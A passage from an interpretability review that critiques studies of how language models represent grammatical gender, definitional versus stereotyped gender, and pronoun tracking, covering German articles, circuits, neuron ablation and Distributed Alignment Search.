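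The experiments are therefore good evidence that a model's article predictions depend on more than gender and case, but much weaker evidence that models lack a gender variable. Drechsel and colleagues go too far when they suggest that, because models do not follow a strict rule even for a small and regular set of articles, they must also memorise more complex grammar.

Ambiguous articles also do not seem to mislead these models much in ordinary use. Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, tested GermanBERT and GermanGPT-2 on sentences in which a plural noun follows a singular subject, as in "the position against the demonstrations". German speakers sometimes wrongly use a plural verb in such sentences, and they do so more often when the plural noun has the article "die", which could also mark a subject, than when it has the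 dative "den", which could not. In GermanGPT-2, making the second noun plural lowered the surprisal (negative log probability) of the wrong verb by 0.60 after "die" and 0.66 after "den", a difference well within the margin of error. GermanBERT's attention also differed very little between the two articles. These sentences test number, so they are only indirect evidence about gender.

### The added prediction head

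The results for GermanGPT-2 and Llama are harder to interpret because a left-to-right model has to predict an article before it reaches the noun. Drechsel and colleagues therefore replaced the article with a mask marker and let the model process the words after it. They kept the model fixed and trained a small classifier to choose among the six articles from the average of the model's final activations at the next few positions (three for GermanGPT-2 and five for Llama).

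But the gradients now measure how to change Llama in order to change the classifier's output, and Llama does not use this classifier to choose articles when it writes German. Drechsel and colleagues describe the classifier's performance as "not too great". In both models, h was also a much less reliable guide to the swap than in the German encoders.

Llama was the main exception to spillover, and Drechsel and colleagues tentatively suggest that larger models may memorise less. However, Llama's largest increase in the table is only 0.03 percentage points. Relative to the variation between sentences, the edit affected neutral sentences slightly more (0.12) than the trained cell (0.10), so it was not specific to articles. Llama's edits also shared as many weights with each other as the other models' edits did, and ModernGBERT, the second-largest model, showed strong spillover. The four encoders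 are a better basis for conclusions than Llama because they needed no added classifier.

### Gender features shared across languages

The shared features that *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* identifies in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B are stronger evidence for an abstract gender variable. The researchers found them with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set:

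x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Each direction vᵢ is called a feature, and its strength fᵢ(x) is zero for most features at any one time. The researchers trained the autoencoders on middle-layer activations from mostly English text. They also trained probes for gender, number, tense and other categories in 23 languages and found the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

One feature, number 22860, was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. These languages have no article in common, so the feature cannot simply represent a word form such as "der". Across all the categories tested, the probes depended mostly on the most widely shared features. In Llama, removing the top quarter of the multilingual features reduced the probes' performance to 64% on average, and removing all of them reduced it to 61%.

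The features still reflect how languages combine categories in single words. "Masculine" and "singular" shared 40.6% of their features, compared with an average of 13.9% for all pairs of categories. The researchers attribute this to forms like the French pronoun "il", which is both masculine and singular.

The researchers also tested how the features affect what the model writes. While the model translated between English, French and German, they set one gender feature to a multiple of the highest value they had observed for it. This often changed the gender in the translation, for instance by replacing a feminine pronoun with a masculine one, and rarely affected number or tense. The change did not always work, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly influenced a probe had little effect on the output.

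These results are compatible with those for German articles. A model could represent gender in its middle layers and use weights specific to "der" and "die" near the output. To test this, researchers could strengthen a feminine feature while a model writes German. If "die" replaced "der" for masculine subjects and "der" replaced "dem" in the dative, the feature would be supplying gender to a rule that also uses case. The translation experiment does not test this, because the researchers measured success with a probe that detects gender but does not check whether each article has the right case.

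### Learning the gender of a new noun

Another way to test for memorisation is to use a noun the model has never seen. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina did this in French in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models* (2024), using a small transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time. They created each new noun by averaging the embeddings of two similar nouns of opposite gender, such as the feminine "bague" (ring) and the masculine "bracelet".

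They then gave the model one to ten sentences like "j'ai vu la …" (I saw the …), where the article reveals the gender, and updated only the embeddings, in a single training step. They tested whether the model would choose "vert" or "verte" in "je ne vois pas de … vert/verte" (I don't see a green …). This sentence has no gendered article, and the model had never seen the new noun with either adjective.

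After one example, the LSTM chose the right adjective 96.5% of the time for masculine nouns and 82.4% for feminine ones. With more examples, the transformer reached 98.0% and 88.6%. Both models could also learn a noun's gender from an adjective and use it to choose between the relative pronouns "lequel" and "laquelle" (which), without favouring the masculine. Memorising that a noun goes with "la" would not be enough for either task. The models must have learned agreement classes, in which words that go with "la" also go with "verte" and "laquelle".

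Sukumaran and colleagues are cautious about calling this an abstract gender category, because the update to the transformer changed the embedding of "le" noticeably as well as that of the new noun, even when "le" was not in the examples. The model may therefore store gender partly in the relations between nouns, articles and adjectives, and not only as a property of each noun. They suggest repeating the experiment while updating only the new noun's embedding.

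They also tested 25 native French speakers, who saw one example of each new noun and had to complete a sentence. The speakers did worse than the models and also favoured the masculine. With relative pronouns, they were close to chance on feminine nouns. Such errors therefore do not show that a learner lacks a concept of grammatical gender.

A test in French cannot separate inferring a noun's gender from memorising its article, because "la" is always feminine. Sukumaran and colleagues propose three-gender languages like German as a next step. In German, a researcher could introduce a new noun only after "mit der", which marks it as feminine, and then test it as the subject of a sentence. A model that had memorised the article would choose "der" again, while one that had inferred the noun's gender would choose "die".

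## Sister and nurse: gender by definition and gender by stereotype

English nouns have no agreement class, so articles don't complicate the experiments as they did in Spanish, French and German. The remaining distinction is between gender by definition, as in "sister", and gender by stereotype, as in "nurse". Texts use "she" more often than "he" for both words, so a model that had learned only pronoun statistics would treat the difference as one of degree. A model that represented the meaning "female" should treat it as part of the definition of "sister" but not of "nurse".

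"Nurse" may still affect which pronoun the model predicts. Most nurses are women, so a model with a sound concept of "female" would also predict "she". A preference for "she" after "nurse" is therefore not evidence that the model has learned only conventions of text. We need to know how the model arrives at the pronoun and what would change its prediction.

### Probing for two signals

An early attempt to separate the two kinds of gender is Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*. They studied three encoders (two sizes of BERT, and ELECTRA) and measured a noun's pull on the pronoun by comparing predictions with the noun visible and with it hidden:

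pull = log( p(he) / p(she) ) with the noun − log( p(he) / p(she) ) without it

Averaged over the models, "queen" scored −1.97, "nurse" −1.84 and "nun" −1.35, where negative values favour "she". So "nurse", a job open to men, favoured "she" more strongly than "nun", a word for women only. In BERT large the order was reversed, with "nun" at −0.97 and "nurse" at −0.57. The strength of the preference alone evidently doesn't distinguish definition from stereotype.

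Limisiewicz and Mareček then rotated the activations into new coordinates and trained one probe to predict the pull of a stereotyped noun and another to predict whether a visible pronoun was "he", "she" or "they". They deleted the coordinates that the stereotype probe used, except those that mattered more to the pronoun probe. In the last layer of ELECTRA, this halved the average squared pull of gender-neutral nouns, from 0.367 to 0.186, while nouns like "queen" kept two thirds of theirs. ELECTRA's accuracy at filling in hidden pronouns in passages that mostly name the person also rose, from 65.2% to 70.0%. When they deleted all the stereotype coordinates, its accuracy fell to 50.6%.

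The two signals were partly separable, but they may not have corresponded to definition and stereotype. The stereotype probe used the activation at the hidden pronoun and the other probe used the activation at the hidden noun, so their coordinates could differ simply because the model was predicting different parts of speech. The "factual" labels also came from pronouns in the sentence, not from words like "sister".

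In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) later edited the weights of Llama models with the same aim. They measured how strongly a noun's stereotype and its factual gender each affected the choice between "he" and "she". In Llama 3 8B, an edit meant to protect factual gender reduced the stereotype effect from 0.262 to 0.140 and the factual effect from 0.333 to 0.209. A similar edit without the protection reduced them to 0.084 and 0.157. The protected edit preserved more of both effects but was no more selective.

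### The GKnow prompts

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, asked which parts of a model produce each kind of prediction. Their prompts cross five kinds of evidence for a person's gender with five kinds of word for the model to predict. The circuit analysis concentrates on pronouns and gender words because the expected words of the other three kinds had very low probabilities.

| Evidence | Predict a pronoun | Predict a gender word |
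|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | not used | "She identifies as" (female) |
| Gender word | "The woman is nice, isn't" (she) | not used |
| First name | "Mary is nice, isn't" (she) | "Mary identifies as" (female) |
| Definition | "The sister is nice, isn't" (she) | "The sister identifies as" (female) |
| Stereotype | "The nurse is nice, isn't" (she) | "The nurse identifies as" (female) |

The stereotyped terms are 40 occupations and 62 traits, such as "nurturing" and "stubborn". The traits also include "feminine" and "masculine", which are not really stereotypes. Veloso and Schütze used 6,992 of the full benchmark's 91,490 prompts. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B, two of the models that An and colleagues had tested with first names.

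Llama predicts pronouns differently after nouns like "sister" than after nouns like "nurse". On average, "she" had a probability of 54.5% after nouns that are female by definition and 14.6% after nouns with a female stereotype, while "he" had a probability of 66.1% after nouns that are male by definition and 55.1% after nouns with a male stereotype. The smaller difference for "he" suggests that it is close to a default when the noun leaves gender open.

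### Finding and comparing circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on a task. The components here are attention heads (the separate units of an attention module) and the small networks in each layer. A connection, or edge, carries the output of one component u to a later component v. Veloso and Schütze scored each edge with a method called EAP-IG:

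score(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · average of ∂L/∂zᵥ

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the original prompt and z′ᵤ is its output on a prompt with the gender changed. The gradient ∂L/∂zᵥ measures how much the model's error L depends on the input to v, and the method averages this gradient over five steps between the two prompts. An edge gets a large score if changing the gender changes what the edge carries and that change affects the prediction.

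They then built a circuit from the highest-scoring edges, adding 10,000 at a time, until its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour it recovered, was at least 80%. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges in both by the number in at least one, and also ran each circuit on the other's prompts. The table compares the stereotype circuit for gender words in Llama with the other circuits for gender words.

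| Other circuit | Overlap of edges | Stereotype circuit on the other's prompts | Other circuit on stereotype prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun ("She") | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| First name ("Mary") | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Definition ("sister") | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The stereotype circuit fully recovered Llama's behaviour on prompts with explicit pronouns, compared with 0.80 on its own prompts. It did the same in OLMo. Veloso and Schütze conclude that factual and stereotypical gender are "severely entangled".

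But the pronoun circuit recovered only 42% of the behaviour on stereotype prompts, and the two circuits shared only a small fraction of their combined edges. A difference in size could explain both facts. A circuit of 10,000 edges that lay entirely inside one of 120,000 would have an overlap of 0.08, and the larger circuit could do everything the smaller one does. If so, getting from "nurse" to "female" uses all the edges that getting from "she" to "female" uses, plus many more. A large circuit may also do well on other prompts because it contains more of the model. Testing an equally large circuit for an unrelated task would help check this.

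The way the researchers changed the prompts is a more serious problem. For stereotype prompts, they replaced the noun with an explicit gender word such as "male" or "woman". The edge scores therefore compare "nurse" with an explicitly male word, not with another stereotyped job. Edges that carry the explicit gender of the replacement can score highly even if the model doesn't use them for "nurse". Some of the sharing could come from this choice, and comparing "nurse" with "plumber" would avoid this problem.

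Overlap also depends heavily on the word to be predicted. In Llama, the stereotype circuits for pronouns and for gender words have an edge overlap of only 0.11, although they use the same evidence, compared with 0.46 for the definition and stereotype circuits for pronouns. Much of what the two pronoun circuits share may therefore help produce "she" or "he" after earlier steps have determined the gender, like the late step that could explain the spillover between German articles.

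### Removing neurons

Veloso and Schütze next looked at neurons, the individual units inside the small networks. To estimate how much a neuron contributes to a prediction, they raised its value from zero to its actual level a in 20 steps and averaged the effect on the probability P of the expected word:

contribution = a · average of ∂P/∂a

They picked the neurons that contributed most to predicting gender words from stereotypes and set them to zero. The table shows how Llama divided the probability among the expected word, the word for the other gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person").

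| Prompts | Word | No neurons removed | 10 removed | 50 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | Expected | 67.7% | 63.6% | 47.0% |
| Stereotype | Other gender | 28.9% | 26.4% | 23.8% |
| Stereotype | Neutral | 3.4% | 10.0% | 29.2% |
| Factual | Expected | 91.5% | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| Factual | Other gender | 7.2% | 7.9% | 12.4% |
| Factual | Neutral | 1.3% | 2.0% | 7.8% |

Removing 50 "stereotype" neurons lowered the probability of the expected word by 20.7 points on stereotype prompts and 11.6 points on factual ones. On stereotype prompts, the lost probability went to the neutral word, and the odds of the expected gendered word over the other gendered word barely changed, from about 2.3 to 1 to about 2 to 1. On factual prompts, those odds halved, from about 13 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. The odds are rough because they come from average probabilities, but by this measure the removal did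 more damage to factual gender, even though the drop in points was larger on stereotype prompts.

Removing 50 random neurons had no measurable effect. Removing only neurons specific to the stereotype prompts did not help either, as the expected word gained about 0.3 points on both kinds of prompt. The neurons that matter for stereotypes in Llama mostly matter for other evidence too. Of the 100 most important neurons for predicting a gender word from a stereotype, 57 were also among the top 100 for predicting it from a definition.

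The size of the damage depends on the removal method. Setting a neuron to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. When Veloso and Schütze instead set the 50 neurons to their average values, the figure for the expected word in Llama fell only to 61.5% on stereotype prompts and 88.2% on factual ones. In OLMo, the same procedure lowered it from 63.7% to 49.8% on stereotype prompts and from 90.1% to 57.5% on factual ones, so the drop was larger on factual prompts. In both models, no version of the removal that substantially weakened stereotypes left factual gender intact.

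Some of the shared neurons seem to act close to the output. One in OLMo's last layer was important for predicting pronouns from gender words, names, definitions and stereotypes. The researchers multiplied its output by the matrix that turns activations into word scores, and found "she", "her" and "woman" together at one extreme of the resulting scores. A neuron like this could contribute to any process that ends in "she", whether the cue was a definition or a stereotype.

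### One association or one concept

The shared circuits and neurons have at least two possible explanations. The model may have a single association between words and "she" that is strong for "sister" and weaker for "nurse". Or it may have a concept of a female person that it applies with certainty to "sister" and as a guess to "nurse". Both explanations predict this overlap, so the GKnow results don't show which is correct.

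Sharing also occurs in the other direction, from a person's gender to a stereotyped job. In *Observable Propagation*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2023) traced outputs of GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open model, to a first name in the prompt. They computed which direction in the name's activation most favours "she" over "he", and which most favours "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" over "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor". The two directions were nearly identical along two pathways through the model, with cosine similarities of 0.966 and 0.977. The direction therefore affects more than pronouns, but it could represent either a female person or a general association with words that accompany "she".

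Experiments on people disagree about whether readers process gender by definition differently from gender by stereotype. In *Brain potentials reflect violations of gender stereotypes*, a 1997 study of 28 readers, reflexive pronouns that clashed with a noun's gender produced the same kind of electrical response in the brain for both, but the response was larger for definitions. *Beyond Gender Stereotypes in Language Comprehension* reports a difference in kind, with a single response to clashes with words like "mother" and a two-part response to clashes with stereotypes. *When "He" Can Also Be "She"*, a study of Mandarin, found no difference. Readers in all three studies presumably knew that mothers are female and that nurses need not be, so responses that are similar or differ only in degree don't imply that a reader, or a model, lacks the distinction.

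A better test would add evidence that contradicts the noun. Researchers could choose a stereotyped noun and a definitional one with about the same pull on the pronoun, such as "nurse" (−2.85) and "nun" (−2.47) in BERT base, and then add that the person had been a monk or was somebody's husband. If the model simply adds up associations, then

log( p(he) / p(she) ) = baseline + pull of the noun + pull of the context

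where the baseline is the value with neither the noun nor the context visible. The new evidence should then move both nouns towards "he" by about the same amount. If the model has a concept of a female person and knows what the words mean, "nurse" should give way, because a nurse can be a husband. "Nun" should resist, or the model should take the pronoun to refer to someone else.

Klein and colleagues report a partial result of this kind for their Dutch model. The word for "plumber" often stayed on the male side of the gender direction after "she", while job titles with an explicitly female ending moved to the female side even when the context conflicted. The result for the endings fits either explanation, but the result for "plumber" favours learned associations, since an explicit statement should override a stereotype. However, this is one small model, and a noun's position on the gender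 direction need not match the pronoun the model would choose.

A model might pass the test because it has learned, one noun at a time, which nouns keep their gender despite contrary evidence. Researchers could therefore also intervene on the shared neurons, replacing their values in a sentence about a nurse with those from a sentence about a man. If only the pronoun changed, the neurons would be part of a mechanism for choosing pronouns. If the model also changed its answers to questions such as whether the nurse could be a grandmother, but not its answers about nursing, a concept of gender would be the better explanation.

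### What "female" could mean

The concept could be sex or gender, because "female" can refer to a person's body or to their social category or identity. In the GKnow prompts, "male", "female", "man" and "woman" all count as gender words, so the circuits found with these prompts cannot distinguish sex from gender.

In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) examined how closely models connect sex characteristics with gender identities. They gave 16 models, with between 60 million and 71 billion parameters, prompts such as "The person who has testosterone is" and compared the probabilities of seven continuations: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". The prompts covered ten sex characteristics, from chromosomes and hormones to "male" and "female".

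The largest Llama and Mixtral models gave the conventional answer the highest probability in all ten contexts. In each of five model families, the largest model always ranked "a man" or "a woman" first. Hafner and colleagues also scored how much more probable the conventional pairings were than the others. This score rose from 0.42 in the smallest model to 3.22 in Mixtral, and its rank correlation with model size was 0.89.

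This score partly reflects how common the terms are. A model that ignored the sex characteristic altogether would still score above zero if it found "a man" and "a woman" more probable than "genderfluid" in every context. A second measure avoids this by keeping the continuation fixed and changing the characteristic:

log p(a woman | estrogen) − log p(a woman | testosterone)

By this measure, "a woman" was usually more probable with female characteristics and "a man" with male ones. For "a man", the pattern became more consistent in larger models. The connection between sex and gender is therefore real, even if the first score exaggerates it.

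Hafner and colleagues compared the less common terms with random nouns such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". The largest T5 model gave all five terms lower probabilities than the typical random noun, and Mixtral did so for "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". Hafner and colleagues take the T5 result as a sign that the model may not have learned that the terms describe people. This is weak evidence, because a model can represent the meaning of a rare word and still assign it a low probability.

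The audit shows that the models' predictions connect gender words to facts about bodies as well as to pronouns. "Estrogen" raises the probability of "a woman" in a sentence with no gendered pronoun or name, although this too could come from words that appear together in text. The audit measured only predictions, so it doesn't show what any direction inside the models represents.

A probe trained on "sister" and "brother" could therefore track sex, gender or the usual pronoun, since all three agree in most text. Bolukbasi and colleagues deliberately kept "she" associated with "ovarian cancer" and "he" with "prostate cancer" in their edited embeddings. Hafner and colleagues criticise this for treating sex and gender as the same thing. Sentences about transgender people could separate sex from gender. If a text describes a woman with XY chromosomes and calls her "she", a direction for sex should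 place her on the male side and a direction for gender on the female side. A direction for pronouns would also place her on the female side, so separating gender from pronouns would require text that refers to her without pronouns.

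## Pronouns in context: following the person or repeating a word

A princess is female by definition, and "her" is common in sentences about princesses. A model that continues "The princess lost" with "her" could therefore be relying on what "princess" means or on which words usually follow it. Researchers have traced this prediction through the weights of a small model.

### From "princess" to "her"

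Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a model with four layers and 67 million weights. After "The princess lost", it gave "her" a probability of 58.6%. They rewrote each of the model's weight matrices W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece c responds to one direction in the incoming activation (v_c) and adds some amount of another direction (u_c) to the result. For this sentence, a search for a small set of pieces that would still produce "her" without the others found a set of 150.

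Two separate pathways contributed most to "her". One starts at "princess", passes through the small network of the first layer, and reaches the position of "lost" through attention in the last layer. When the researchers removed the final piece of this pathway, the model's top prediction became "his". The other pathway starts at "lost" and seems to make a pronoun more likely after the verb. Much of it also appeared for "The prince lost", so it probably has little to do with gender.

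Bushnaq and colleagues describe the first pathway as carrying "femaleness". One of its pieces responds to women's names and to sentences about women, but also to unrelated text, some of it scientific. This pattern could reflect an association with "her" just as well as a concept of being female. The attention step isn't specific to people either, since it passes on information about the preceding word in almost any sentence. In "The princess who fought the king lost", the word before "lost" is "king", so this pathway alone would pass on the wrong person's gender.

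For "The prince lost", the model gave "his" a probability of 51.2%. The pathway from "prince" was less specific, responding in both male and female contexts. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only the six parts of the model that mattered most for the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". The model seems to default to "his" unless something female overrides it.

The 150 pieces don't explain the whole prediction. Removing all the other pieces at once raised the probability of "her" to nearly 100%, higher than in the full model. In a harder test, the researchers searched for the partial removal of the other pieces that did the most damage. This lowered the probability to 44.3%, so some of what they had left out matters. A graph of only six pieces, containing little beyond the two pathways, reached 89.5% on the easier test and less than 0.05% on the harder one. Six pieces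 are enough to produce "her", but the full model also has to suppress other continuations. The faithfulness scores of the circuits for "sister" and "nurse" came from a test closer to the easier one, since it used only one way of removing the rest of the model.

### Swapping directions in attention heads

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, intervened on similar signals in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights. Their prompts have the form "So Mary is a very good athlete, isn't", where the model should answer "she". They split the output of each attention head into fixed directions:

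output = Σ σₖ (ν · uₖ) vₖ

Here ν is what the head has gathered from the earlier words. The weights fix uₖ, vₖ and σₖ, so only the number ν · uₖ depends on the prompt. For one direction in the tenth of the model's twelve layers, which favours "his" and "he", ν · uₖ averaged 0.115 on prompts about men and −0.453 on prompts about women.

The researchers replaced these numbers in a few directions with the averages for the other gender, and added the resulting change to the activation just before the model's output. The table shows how often the model's prediction switched, among prompts where it had originally chosen the expected pronoun.

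| Strength of the change | "he" became "she" | "she" became "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| Doubled | 100% | 67.0% |
| Five times | 100% | 100% |

Ahmad and colleagues' claim that the swaps flip predictions with perfect accuracy holds only after amplification, and the amplified results are weak evidence. Because the directions point towards words like "she" and "he", adding enough of a direction just before the output will make the model predict the matching word, whether or not it normally relies on that direction. The results at natural strength are more informative. They show that these directions account for most of the preference for "he" but leave much of the preference for "she" in place.

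The output words a direction favours are a poor guide to the information it carries. The strongest direction the researchers list favours "herself" and "her", but its value was almost the same on prompts about men (0.755) as on prompts about women (0.774), so it carries hardly any information about who the sentence describes.

Neither experiment can separate meaning from association, because "princess" and "Mary" both suggest a female person and tend to appear with "she" and "her". Separating them requires a person whose pronoun the model can't predict from the noun.

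### A technician called "they"

Suppose a text reads "The technician felt that they were having a bad day. The customer was full of energy, because she had slept well. The technician said that … had completed the repair." A model that keeps track of the technician should fill the gap with "they". One that repeats the latest pronoun would use "she", and one that relies on a stereotype about technicians would use "he".

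*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* introduced this kind of test in 2024. It found that models reused a person's pronoun fairly reliably only when the text mentioned nobody else, and even then did better with "he" than with "she" or singular "they". Adding a single sentence about a second person sharply reduced accuracy. Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, found that reasoning training helped but left models just above random guessing.

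German nouns give the model more help, because "die Tierärztin" (the female vet) already calls for "sie" (she). The models in *GRUFF* handle this agreement almost perfectly when the context contains no irrelevant pronoun. But a sentence about another person could still mislead them, and in most errors they repeated that person's pronoun. With one such sentence, these repetitions made up about 86% of one small German encoder's errors.

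Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the three strategies inside models. In the first, which they call group binding, the model stores "technician" and "they" as a pair and retrieves the pronoun when "technician" comes up again. The other two are stereotype and recency (repeating the latest pronoun). They tested ten models with 1 to 72 billion weights, and ran their full search on six of the smaller ones. They gave each model the text as a multiple-choice question with "he", "she" and "they" as the options.

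### Distributed Alignment Search

The search needs two texts, a base and a source. The researchers run the model on both, copy part of the source's activation into the base's, and see whether the answer changes as a given strategy predicts. Distributed Alignment Search finds which part to copy:

h′ = R⁻¹[ (1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source ]

R rotates an activation into new coordinates. The list m has a 1 for each coordinate taken from the source and a 0 for each one kept from the base. The symbol ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and R⁻¹ rotates the result back. Fabien's swap of a single gender direction is the special case where m has only one 1.

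The method adjusts R to make the edited model's answers match the strategy's predictions as often as possible. Trinley and colleagues used a version that also learns the size of the subspace, which is the number of coordinates to copy. The method's score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of held-out pairs on which the edited model gives the predicted answer.

For each strategy, they built a dataset of 14,400 pairs, each with a base text and a source text. The base texts in all three datasets are like the technician text. In each source text, two strategies predict the same pronoun and the third predicts a different one.

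| Dataset isolates | Binding predicts | Recency predicts | Stereotype predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | she | she | he |
| Recency | he | she | he |
| Binding | she | he | he |

If copying a subspace from a source in the last row produces "she", for example, the subspace must carry the technician's stated pronoun.

### What the search found

Trinley and colleagues found a subspace for every strategy in all six models. The table gives each strategy's score on the dataset that isolates it.

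| Model | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Random guessing among three pronouns would score about 0.33, so most of these results are well above chance, but the stereotype score for OLMo 1B is not.

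Trinley and colleagues defined a model's stereotype for an occupation as the pronoun it preferred without any context. OLMo 1B preferred "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse, and Qwen 7B did so for all except nurse. OLMo 7B preferred "she" for nearly everyone, including surgeons and engineers. In these models, the "stereotype" is mostly a default pronoun that has little to do with the occupation. In OLMo 1B, it is always the same in the base and the source, so copying it from one to the other cannot change anything.

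A search this flexible can also find structure that isn't there. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that nearly any network, even one that cannot do the task, can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between activations and strategy can be complicated enough. A rotation is linear and therefore much less flexible, which makes the results here more credible. But the held-out pairs come from the same templates as the training pairs. A good control would be to search for a strategy the model surely doesn't use, such as choosing a pronoun by the first letter of the occupation, and see how high that strategy scores.

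To find out whether the three subspaces are distinct, Trinley and colleagues tested each one, unchanged, on all three datasets. The binding and stereotype subspaces tended to do well or badly on the same datasets, while the recency subspace followed a different pattern. These are the scores for Qwen 7B.

| Subspace | Recency dataset | Binding dataset | Stereotype dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
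| Stereotype | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Recency | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

They conclude that binding and stereotype largely share a subspace and that recency has its own. The evidence for a separate recency mechanism is fairly good. The evidence for sharing is indirect, because two subspaces can have similar scores without overlapping. Comparing the two rotations directly would settle whether they overlap. The datasets also don't seem to isolate the strategies as cleanly as intended. In four of the six models, the recency subspace outperformed the binding subspace on the dataset meant to isolate binding.

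### How much the three strategies explain

Trinley and colleagues then combined the strategies into a formula. If binding predicts pronoun g, recency r and stereotype s, the score of each possible answer a is

score(a) = w_G·[a = g] + w_R(r)·[a = r] + w_S(s)·[a = s]

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. They fitted the weights w separately for each of the ten models, and report that the mixture predicts 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour.

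That figure measures the similarity (one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence) between the predicted and actual probabilities of the three pronouns, not the share of answers the formula gets right. Even a poor prediction can score high on this measure. If a model gives one pronoun 60% and the other two 20% each, a formula that always predicts an even three-way split would score about 0.95.

The mixture also fits almost as well with some parts removed. Removing binding changed the similarity by at most 0.024 in any model, and in OLMo 13B the similarity rose from 0.953 to 0.975. The full formula could always set the binding weight to zero, so a rise of that size suggests that the fit is noisy. With stereotype as the only strategy, the similarity was still between 0.870 and 0.991. Removing recency and stereotype together usually lowered the similarity most, most clearly in Qwen 7B, where it fell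 from 0.915 to 0.700.

Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype. This may be right, but the subspaces don't establish it. For the mixture, they copied whole activations from source to base, without the rotations that the search had found. The results therefore show that the three strategies together describe the models' answers well, but not how much each subspace contributes when a model answers normally.

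### Two copying routes

The last experiment tested which attention heads carry the pronoun to the point where the model answers. Earlier work had found that some heads copy individual tokens while others copy whole words as units of meaning. Trinley and colleagues expected binding and stereotype to use the whole-word heads, because both link a pronoun to an occupation, and recency to use the token heads.

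They wrote passages in which the sentences about the technician and the customer came in either order. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from one version to the other and ranked the heads by their effect on the pronoun. They then switched off the highest-ranked heads on 50 new passages.

The route that retrieves the technician's pronoun depended heavily on a few heads in every model except Llama. Switching off 11 heads reduced accuracy from 94% to 16% in OLMo 1B and from 80% to 16% in OLMo 7B. Switching off the same number of random heads lowered it by at most 7 points in any model. Llama's accuracy fell only from 100% to 96%, no more than with random heads.

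The route that repeats the latest pronoun was usually spread over more heads. In OLMo 1B, the researchers had to switch off 72 heads to reduce accuracy from 80% to 44%, and even switching off 72 random heads lowered it by 22 points. But in Qwen 7B, switching off a single head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, which suggests that repetition does not always depend on many heads. Llama also improved. The two routes therefore seem to compete, and a model may have the right pronoun available but still give the wrong answer because the other route is stronger.

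The claim that binding and stereotype share a route needs more evidence. In the researchers' example of the first route, the technician is "he", which is also the stereotypical pronoun in most of these models. Heads that favour "he" in such a passage could be retrieving the pronoun from the text or following the model's stereotype of a technician. Using only technicians called "she" or "they" would separate these explanations. The overlapping circuits for "sister" and "nurse" are similarly ambiguous, because the overlap could reflect one concept or just a common last step.

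### What a bound pair contains

Binding is the strategy closest to following a person. A model that outputs "they" for the technician, despite the stereotype and the customer's "she", has connected a pronoun with the right individual in the text. It couldn't do this using only information about which pronouns usually accompany "technician".

But the pair ⟨technician, they⟩ need not include anything about gender. Trinley and colleagues point out that the binding comes from the words appearing together in the first sentence, and that more adversarial texts might break it. The test sentence also repeats the noun, so a model could find the earlier "technician" and copy the pronoun that followed it, without representing a person. Replacing the second "technician" with "the person who came to fix the boiler" would make such copying much harder.

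Some German speakers use "xier", a recently invented gender-neutral pronoun. The models tested in *GRUFF* almost never produced such pronouns on their own, even after gender-neutral nouns, but they could reuse one once a sentence had introduced it. The models may have encoded something about what "xier" conveys, but they could have reused it just by copying the word.

"He" and "she" nearly always indicate gender, so a subspace that changes the model's answer from one pronoun to the other could encode either the gender or the pronoun itself.

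### Singular "they"

Singular "they" breaks that link. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) distinguishes plural "they", generic "they" (as in "any expert worth their salt") and specific "they", which refers to one particular person. Specific "they" covers people whose gender the writer doesn't know as well as non-binary people, so a technician called "they" could be a man, a woman or neither.

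This makes "they" a useful test, but the scores from Trinley and colleagues are hard to interpret. The table shows how often three of their models chose the correct pronoun when the text mentioned one person and when it mentioned two.

| Model | "he": one person, two people | "she": one person, two people | "they": one person, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.6%, 33.3% | 61.1%, 24.4% | 100%, 97.0% |
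| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.4%, 90.5% | 53.3%, 34.5% | 13.3%, 3.7% |
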